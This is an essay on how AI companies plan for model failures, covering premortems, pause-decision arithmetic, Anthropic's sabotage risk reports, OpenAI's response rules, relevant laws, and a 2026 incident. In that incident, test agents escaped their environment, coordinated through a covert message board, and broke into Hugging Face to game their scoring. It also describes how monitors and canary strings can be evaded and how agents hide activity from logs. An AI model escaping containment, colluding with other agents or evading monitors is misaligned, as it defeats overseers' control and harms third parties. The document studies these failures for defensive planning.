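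The proposal guards against the real danger that people will get used to warning signs, as shuttle managers got used to falling foam. Its weakness is that nobody actually wrote the commitment in 2020, so each side can imagine one that suits it, with a trigger broad enough to have been met already or too narrow ever to be met. A company could get much of the benefit by asking its staff today to write down, date and lock away what they would consider unacceptable in a model two years from now.

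Other critics think the approach drew effort away from laws that would slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Defenders reply that campaigns to slow AI have made little progress either, while companies now routinely test for dangerous capabilities and add matching safeguards.

A company could also make its rules harder to weaken without fixing them permanently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It released five versions between February and July 2026. Requiring 90 days' notice for any change that weakens a safeguard, and exempting models already in training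 from that change, would let the company revise its rules as it learns but make it hard to rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### From a failure story to a plan

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that maintains customers' software overnight. In the premortem, an engineer writes that six weeks after launch, a customer discovers that the agent has been turning off activity logs for 19 days. The leader asks what the company did to cause this. During training, the monitoring system ended any session it flagged, which counted as a failed task. So the model was more likely to succeed when it left less activity for the system to monitor.

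The team should first change the release. It can remove the agent's permission to alter logs and stop counting flagged sessions as ordinary failures. It can also adopt an if-then commitment: if tests show that the model can turn off a log without the monitor detecting it, the agent won't work unattended until there is a second log it can't reach. The failure plan covers the possibility that these measures fail.

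| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Failure story | The agent turns off customers' logs, and nobody notices for 19 days |
| Trigger | The log of a running session goes silent for five minutes, or the agent tries to change a logging setting |
| Owner | The engineer on duty may suspend sessions; only the head of safety may restart them |
| Deadline | Suspend within 10 minutes, tell the customer within 24 hours, decide on a restart within three days |
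| Action | Suspend the session, copy its records to separate storage and check what the agent changed; if a second customer is affected within a week, suspend that version for everyone |

A log with no new entries triggers the plan, whatever the reason. The plan is therefore useful even if the cause differs from the one in the engineer's story, but a network fault will trigger it too. The company needs to decide how many false alarms it is willing to act on.

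### When an alarm justifies a pause

Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss that pausing would avoid if it is, and $C$ the cost of pausing. If the engineer pauses, the company pays $C$ whether or not the alarm is real. If the engineer carries on, the company loses $L$ with probability $p$, an average loss of $p \times L$. It should therefore pause if

$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

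Suppose one overnight run in 200 is truly bad, the monitor detects 90% of the bad runs, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of 20,000 runs, 100 are bad and 90 of those set off the alarm. So do 995 of the 19,900 harmless runs. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$p = \frac{90}{90 + 995} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8%. If suspending a session costs \$200 in delayed work and would avoid a \$20,000 loss, $C/L$ is 1%. Since 8% is more than 1%, the engineer should pause, even though 11 alarms in 12 are false. Someone who has already dealt with several false alarms that week will be tempted to ignore the next one, which is a good reason to do the calculation beforehand.

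The pause also gives the engineer time for a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, a second alarm raises $p$ to about 62%, and an all-clear lowers it to 0.9%, just under the 1% needed to justify staying paused. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that has learned to hide its behaviour from one monitor may well hide it from a similar one.

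The answer also depends on how common bad runs are, which nobody knows for a new model. If one run in 2,000 is bad, the first alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real, and under the rule, the company would carry on. A company that underestimates the rate of bad runs tenfold could ignore alarms it should act on.

The decision to pause also depends on whose losses the company counts, which is the incentive problem Mengesha describes. A company bears the full loss from its own pause, but customers or the public may bear much of the damage from a failure. In this example, a company that counts less than about 12% of that damage as its own will decide not to pause.

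Anthropic's argument about competitors also concerns $L$, because $L$ includes only the loss that a pause avoids. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, a long pause by one company may avoid little loss. That reasoning hardly applies to the agent and its logs, because suspending the session would not lead a rival to damage this customer's records. Competition is therefore a poor reason for not having a failure plan.

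Often nobody knows $L$. The engineer can instead calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify pausing, which is $C/p$, or about 12 times the cost of pausing. For a \$200 pause, that threshold is \$2,400. People who can't estimate the damage from a missing log may still agree that it could easily exceed \$2,400.

If they have several estimates, they should use the probability-weighted average, not the most likely one. Say there is a 95% chance that the loss would be \$1,000 and a 5% chance that it would be \$200,000. The most likely loss gives $0.083 \times 1{,}000 = \$83$, which is too little to justify the pause. The average loss is \$10,950, of which \$10,000 comes from the 5% chance of the larger loss. Using the average gives about \$900, which easily justifies the pause.

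That becomes a problem when a catastrophe is possible, because people can justify any pause after any alarm by putting a large enough number on the worst case, or get the opposite answer by leaving the worst case out. The formula then only reflects what each person already believed. Short pauses mostly avoid this difficulty, since suspending one session for an hour is worthwhile on almost any estimate of the damage. For a pause of several months, the company should settle in advance who decides when estimates differ, and whether the model stays off in the meantime.

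## What AI companies write down before they deploy a model

AI companies' rules for pausing a model mostly cover failures the companies have already imagined. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models could go wrong, but write less about what staff should do if that happens.

In their best-known pre-deployment documents, AI companies argue about how likely a failure is. A premortem instead starts by assuming that the launch has already failed. Companies may well run premortems without publishing them, since most managers would rather not release a frank list of ways to fail. The lack of a well-known public example therefore doesn't show that companies don't run them.

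### Nine pathways to catastrophe

The nearest public equivalent is a risk report, a developer's written argument about how a particular model could cause serious harm and how likely that is. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 covers only sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattering users.

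A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why Anthropic chose the more modest term "risk report" for its document. Safety cases in other industries often draw on decades of failure statistics, and AI has nothing comparable.

Bowman's team had first hoped to make three separate arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend any, and that staff would notice and stop an attempt. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can do a good deal of harm by simple means. Tests of a model's usual character can't rule out a rare lapse in one odd conversation. No frontier company had all the systems needed to catch every attempt in time.

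Anthropic therefore combined partial evidence. It claims that Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take longer than tens of minutes, can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. It then applies these claims to nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Each pathway is an early step, such as the model copying itself out of the company, after which a catastrophe becomes more likely.

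For each pathway, Anthropic describes the mechanism and estimates both how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It then grades each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. These are its grades for four of the nine pathways.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its apparent lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring and related safeguards |
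|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Simple actions, often | Strong | Weak |
| Leaking company secrets | Simple actions, rarely | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Difficult actions, rarely | Moderate | Strong |
| Running inside the company for a long time without permission | Difficult actions, fairly often | Moderate | Weak |

The number of actions a model needs matters because each one gives staff another chance to catch the model. If monitoring catches each action with probability $q$, independently of the others, a model that needs $n$ actions goes unnoticed with probability $(1-q)^n$. With an invented $q$ of 5%, a single leak goes unnoticed 95% of the time, but a campaign of 50 actions goes unnoticed only 8% of the time. This helps explain why Anthropic felt least able to rule out leaking, although that pathway was also the furthest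 from direct catastrophic harm.

Anthropic grades monitoring as weak against a model that often does research badly on purpose, although the same formula implies it should work well. The formula assumes that the chances of catching each attempt are independent, and here they are not. A model could write a sloppy experiment without reasoning about why, and a monitor that misses this once will probably miss it every time. Anthropic relies more on the model's apparent lack of motive and on the people who took part in every critical piece of its research. It thought such sabotage was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for any one experiment.

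In a premortem on the same pathway, the leader might announce that a year of safety research was worthless because the model had been spoiling it, and ask why nobody noticed. Anthropic instead had to explain in its report why this probably wouldn't happen, a task that invites confirmation bias. To counter this, it asked an internal team to write a critique and gave METR an unredacted copy of the report. Both reviewers disagreed with parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was low. METR (2025) also made recommendations about tracking incidents, a subject that became important the following summer.

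Part of the work by Bowman's team resembled a premortem. The team supposed that the model had done something strange, then asked who would see it, whom that person would tell, whether anyone's pager would go off and how quickly people would respond. Answering these questions took most of the last several months of a six-month project and meant talking to hundreds of people. Along the way, the team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the pathways. A one-hour premortem might well have missed it, because knowledge of the company's systems was spread across so many people.

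The team had also written detailed safety cases for imaginary future models, and Bowman found that working on one for a real model dramatically changed the team's priorities. That is a reason to hold a premortem on a particular release, with its actual permissions and duty roster, rather than on advanced AI in general.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 but didn't publish *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on the model until the end of October, too late to affect the release. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call it practice for possible future obligations. During the outside review, two newer models that the report doesn't cover had already shown signs of recognising tests.

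### Later reports and the decision to release

Anthropic soon promised a risk report for every future model that advances the frontier. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) dates its report on Claude Opus 4.6 to 10 February 2026. In that report, Anthropic again focused on harm the model itself might cause and included a section on how it would respond. In a broader report covering the same model, Anthropic described eight sabotage pathways and added the risks of AI automating AI research.

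Outside reviewers agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Their confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use in a review, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release the model.

The record of incidents was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026, but the company discovered this only in August. Staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such cases involving Claude models, but the search missed the batch containing this one. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

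In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models meant harm. They do show that a company can publish a careful argument about a model without knowing what an earlier version did the month before. None of the nine pathways in the pilot report involved a model breaking into strangers' computers during a test, although the report focused on steps towards a catastrophe and might reasonably have left this out.

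Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised around eight claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment running through all of its behaviour. A later claim is that, if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are still "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is closer to a premortem than any of the pilot's three general claims, because it covers what would happen after the main line of defence had failed.

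Another claim, that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, deserves caution because the London clinic's staff also trusted hazard lists that proved incomplete. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is useful only to the extent that Claude is trustworthy.

The August report includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, so this kind of document now covers an earlier stage of the process. Anthropic also plans to describe in its risk reports how it checks a sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave.

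The August report's clearest connection to a release came on 1 September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the report and the newly disclosed incidents. Anthropic changed the rating in response to incidents but still released the models, which may be the right decision at a low level of risk. A rating would constrain Anthropic more if the company had published beforehand what it would do differently at each level.

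### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to require this, because it happened before release.

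Anthropic's pilot could describe a finished model and draw on months of experience with it. During training, the model keeps changing, so last week's test results may no longer apply. A safety case for training probably has to depend more on containment and monitoring, which should work however the model changes. It also needs somebody with the authority to stop an expensive run if the argument no longer holds.

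OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, so its response to past failures is part of the case for continuing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

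### A blueprint for the response

Someone on duty at night needs instructions more than a long argument about risk. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) offers an early blueprint for such instructions, a four-stage process adapted from the methods cybersecurity teams use for incidents.

1. In preparation, the company identifies threats, sets triggers, builds the tools it will need and decides who has authority. It also arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model.
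2. In monitoring and analysis, staff collect information about what the model can do, how it behaves and how people use it. They pass worrying cases to the decision-makers.
3. In execution, the company restricts the model, tells the authorities and its customers, and switches important users to their fallbacks.
4. In recovery and follow-up, staff repair the model, restore service and use what they learned to revise the earlier stages.

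The company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The milder options matter because customers come to rely on a model, and a manager whose only other choice is a total shutdown may well do nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. The change makes AI agents practical for the first time, and journalists later find that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The head of the company's security centre calls an emergency meeting and follows an existing playbook. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and notifies government agencies. It keeps that limit in place for several months while it identifies the people responsible.

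The company in this story learns about the problem from the press, so a good response can limit the damage but not prevent it. The story is also about misuse, so it doesn't cover an agent that misbehaves inside the company that developed it. That agent has no customer account to block, so staff would have to cancel its passwords and cut its network access. The blueprint can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

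O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write into their contracts that they may restrict a model at short notice, so that they have the argument with customers before an emergency. This recommendation takes little effort to follow and is easy to overlook. Their blueprint draws on good practice in other industries, and they didn't test it on AI incidents.

### How quickly a company can stop a model

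OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for training and testing that contains most parts of a failure plan. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off an alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, the opposite of how NASA's managers treated doubts about Columbia.

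OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects the activity, so an agent might carry on for an hour. An hour could be soon enough to stop a slow theft of data but far too late for an agent that is deleting files. The document doesn't name one person who must order the pause or specify who may end it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a 9 November item on Control Room, a tool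 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. If people take 30 minutes to decide, cutting the shutdown time from five minutes to 35 seconds shortens the whole response by only about 13%. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but a company can use one only where the trigger is clear enough for software to recognise, such as an internet connection that shouldn't exist.

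Anthropic's pilot report describes a less definite response. After "just a handful" of unambiguous sabotage attempts, the company could remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. This is part of Anthropic's argument that the risk is low, because a model that expects such a reaction has to avoid detection every time. The argument assumes staff would recognise the attempts and act on them. Anthropic could test this by planting a few realistic sabotage attempts in its own systems and measuring how long people take to respond.

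Returning to an earlier model is harder to plan than stopping one, because customers may have built their software around the newer version. OpenAI's August rule doesn't address this problem, since it covers models in training and testing, which no customer depends on.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Developers can voluntarily follow the safety chapter of the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

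| | What companies must do before an incident | Deadline for reporting one |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Publish their safety protocols | 72 hours |
| EU code | Develop scenarios for each systemic risk and assign responsibility for managing it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

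The EU code comes closest to requiring failure stories, because signatories must work out scenarios for each risk. But a scenario can describe how harm might occur without assuming that it already has, so a company could meet this requirement without running a premortem.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a failure plan, but a company can comply with a general account of its process. The law doesn't require the company to name a trigger, a time limit or the person who may stop a model. It also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not count in California.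 In Europe, the developer might have to report a serious breach within five days. OpenAI has volunteered to disclose a wider range of misalignment.

The law partly covers companies' internal use of their models. OpenAI's framework includes some internal deployments when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

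The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company can have a safety team without a failure plan, so the accord's effect on failure planning will depend largely on whether the January standards require a plan and let auditors test it in a drill.

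### Failure stories in court

Suppose an engineer writes in a premortem that an agent might turn off a customer's logs. The company launches without fixing this, the agent does it, and the customer sues. The note is evidence that the company knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write such things down. O'Brien and colleagues list legal risk among the reasons a developer might hesitate to restrict a model after release.

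Staying silent protects the company less than it seems to, because the engineer can still testify and a company that never considered an obvious danger may look negligent for that reason alone. The note is most damaging if nobody acted on it. If the next page shows that the team removed the agent's permission to change logs and explained why they accepted the remaining risk, the note may help the defence.

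A company could have its lawyers run the premortem to keep the list of possible failures confidential. But the lawyers might also keep it from the engineers who need it, just as secrecy kept a dust forecast from the helicopter pilots in the 1980 Iran hostage rescue attempt. American hospitals have a better arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The safety analyses they prepare for approved outside organisations are generally privileged in court, while patients' medical records remain available as evidence. Lawmakers could protect premortem lists in a similar way and keep records of what a model did available as evidence.

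Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. It is easier to violate a precise deadline than a vague promise, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. To avoid this, companies could file precise deadlines confidentially and explain any they miss, and the state could fine only those that hide a failure or keep repeating it.

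### Plans that attackers and models can read

A published failure plan could show an attacker which alarms to avoid. A model might learn the same thing from its training data or by reading the plan online. In one test in Anthropic's pilot report, Opus 4 did very badly at sabotage when monitoring was intermittent, but was "somewhat competent" when it could easily foresee which situations were monitored.

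Anthropic redacted some passages from the public version, including one reason to be less worried about deliberately bad research and some details of how it filters training data. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text, and Anthropic asked METR and its own internal reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. SB 53 also permits redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but companies must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

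Developers can also mark a document with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets them find the document and leave it out of training data. This works only if people apply the string carefully. Anthropic found that one set of public test materials had a canary string in the collection but not in the individual files, and the company wasn't confident that it had kept those files out of training. A canary string doesn't stop an agent that can browse the web from reading the document.

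Most of a failure plan can be public without helping anyone evade it. An attacker gains little from knowing that staff will pause a model after 30 minutes of doubt, or that the head of safety must approve a restart. The sensitive part is the list of activities the monitors don't cover, and a company should want to close those gaps anyway. If the company publishes who makes each decision and by when, and shows the monitoring details to an auditor, outsiders can at least check whether it followed the plan.

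### When the plan's owner moves on

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

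Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risk. According to OpenAI, the research leaders for these subjects and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. This may work well for a danger that falls within one subject, because a specialist knows it best. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. If a model hacks its way out of a test, the problem involves both cybersecurity and alignment, and each group might reasonably expect the other to lead.

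O'Brien and colleagues recommended that a dedicated team, modelled on the security centres that many companies staff around the clock, maintain response plans. Such a team can lose its staff or budget, so a plan should assign each decision to a role, with a deputy, rather than to a team or a particular employee. After every reorganisation, somebody should send a test alert and check that it reaches a person who still has the authority and passwords to stop the model.

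## The 2026 OpenAI incident as a test of advance planning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The tests were internal, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of this, so the incident provides little evidence about how a company decides to launch a model. It is a better test of response planning. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, and each time the agents kept running or were soon running again.

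OpenAI already had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the plan standardised how staff sort, investigate and report incidents, and let monitoring software, employees or users raise them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough dates and times to show how the company used the warnings it had. The report doesn't describe a premortem before the tests, so the case can't show whether one would have worked.

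### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date | What staff learned | What they did | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet where they weren't allowed to | The news didn't reach the leaders who later ran the July response | 46 before |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, which were using a shared software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 before |
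| 5 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 before |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 after |
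| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | They told Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public | 10 after |

The agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came eight days and seven hours later and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced it publicly on 16 July. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

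OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials its investigators had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. If the two security teams had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection then, though OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect itself.

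After that OpenAI moved quickly. It went public the day after making the connection, and published the full technical report 36 days later.

All three alerts and most of the break-in came at a weekend. The 19 July alert arrived at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The timing could be chance, or researchers may tend to start long runs before they go home on Friday. Either way, a response that depends on who happens to be at work would have been at its weakest.

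### What each warning called for

Hindsight bias makes these warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, or how many were false alarms. It is fairer to ask what a sensible rule written in April would have required staff to do with the facts they had than to ask whether they should have seen the attack coming.

For 26 May, the rule could have been that anyone who sees an agent on the internet in a run that forbids it tells a designated person on duty, who can stop the run, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the behaviour is. The benefit might have been large, because the model behind most of the attack was trained in May and June. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model, and that training sometimes rewarded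 them. Closing the gap in May might have prevented the model from learning some of this behaviour. But the 26 May warning was also the easiest to dismiss, because models often cheat on their tasks, usually by looking up the answers.

By 27 June the responders had identified the test and the message board, and had seen that the agents were using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. Their decision to let the run continue is understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack and signs of an attack are normal. A useful trigger would therefore have been any activity outside the agents' assigned target. The on-call engineer could have been authorized to pause the run on that trigger alone, with a more senior person's approval required to resume it. No customer relied on the run, so a pause would have caused little disruption, and even a small chance of serious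 harm would have justified one under the pause formula.

The response on 5 July was competent by the usual standards of computer security. Staff took the service offline the same day, kept the evidence, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. They told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents were on the internet again by a different route. Zvi's *What Happened* calls the decision to let the models continue "utterly insane". That is harsh, because staff thought they had fixed the problem, but they had fixed only the flaws they knew about, and the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones.

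This also makes it doubtful that a pause on 27 June would have been enough. Staff would probably have repaired the known flaws and restarted, as they did in July, and the agents might well have found another way out. OpenAI needed a condition for restarting even more than a trigger for stopping. For example, it could have required someone to explain why the agents had attacked the service, and then to watch a small run closely before allowing a large one. Like the six-helicopter minimum in 1980, such a condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI came closer to this with its model for very long tasks, when it paused the model's internal use, rebuilt the safety system and turned the incidents into new tests.

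The people deciding on the July restart also lacked information that colleagues had. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance weren't apparent to the leaders in charge of the response, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. A premortem on 6 July might have brought this out. Someone could have asked the group to imagine that, a week later, the agents had broken into another company, and to explain how. But a premortem works only if people with the relevant information attend, and nobody in charge knew that the May team had anything to contribute. A shared log of odd agent behaviour, which someone must search before any restart, would have depended less on luck.

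Another clue came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. These attempts were evidence that something was still trying to get out. The new controls blocked them that day, so a security team could easily take them only as proof that the controls work.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of machines in OpenAI's research systems. A pause within an hour would have come before they read the secrets. However, the alert showed only unusual account activity, and staff didn't immediately know which of their many runs was causing it, so a rule to pause within an hour would have done little good unless they could also identify the run in that time.

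Shutting the model down completely took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of models was off, but it then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. A failure plan for a model should include a list of every copy and where it runs, and somebody should keep that list up to date during normal operation.

### The new response rules

In its August report, OpenAI promises to add a misalignment protocol to its existing incident plan. The protocol will sort behaviour by severity and set the response required at each level. Its triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. Under these definitions, staff would have had to escalate what they saw on 26 May and 27 June, and the blocked attempts of 6 July would also have counted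 as triggers.

The protocol will also establish which teams must join the response and who has the right to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. OpenAI publicly identifies these decision-makers only by function. The right to approve a restart may be the most important addition, given what happened on 7 July, but the report doesn't say what evidence the approver will need.

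Round-the-clock paging now supports the requirement to pause unless staff can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. The company is also working on software that ends a test when nobody answers the page, and tools that stop every run of a given type at once. These would address the early Sunday alert and the difficulty of finding the right run.

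It is less certain that the 30-minute rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. Taken literally, it would have, because the alert was true. But a tired engineer could call such an alert false because hacking is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI should define a false alarm as an alert for activity that didn't happen or happened only inside the assigned target. Engineers could then not keep a run going just because the activity looked harmless.

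The incident also exposed a vague trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached the "critical" level for hacking. One expert thought they had, on a plain reading. But the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for argument, and OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. If experts can't agree days later whether a threshold has been crossed, someone responding to an incident in the middle of the night can't rely on it. The new triggers depend on what agents have done, which is easier to establish.

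In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Stopping one test run in June would have been far less disruptive, although nobody could have known then that these later measures would be the alternative.

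### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. Since the breach began early on 11 July, the page would have come by early on 10 July. The agents had been on the internet since 8 July, so the page could have come as much as three days before the breach. Even one day would have been ample time for a team that is supposed to decide within half an hour.

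The claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a passage in which one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the goal anyway. Software that reads such reasoning should detect statements like this.

But OpenAI tested the idea on an incident whose outcome it already knew. It says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system now in use benefited from that work, its success in finding this attack is weaker evidence that it would find a new one. OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms, and staff soon stop trusting a monitor that raises too many. A better test would run the monitoring system on cases that played no part in its design, such as other companies' incident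 records.

A monitor that would have caught July's agents by reading their reasoning could also do worse on a more capable successor. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour, so a monitor for such a model would have to rely more on what the agent does.

A lack of alerts was only part of the problem. A page on 10 July would have been the third alert in two weeks. Staff looked into the first and let the run continue, and after the second they restarted within two days. The new monitoring would have helped only if staff had responded differently to this page, so OpenAI's claim depends on the new decision rules as much as on the software.

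### What the outside investigators found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

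Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started ever used the board. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, 533 agents were active on it during the main period of the attack, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. A team that imagines one agent going wrong could easily miss this kind of spread. Its risk estimate might be right for an agent working alone but far too low once agents can read each other's messages.

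The agents' motive would have been even harder to guess. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the attack gained them nothing. No premortem would have predicted these details, but a general entry such as "the agents go outside the test to cheat" would have covered them.

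One contributing cause was easier to foresee. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible because the flaw that the agent had to exploit couldn't be exploited. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

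$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Staff planning the test could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't complete. They might then have removed the doubtful tasks, or given agents a way to report that a task was impossible and stop.

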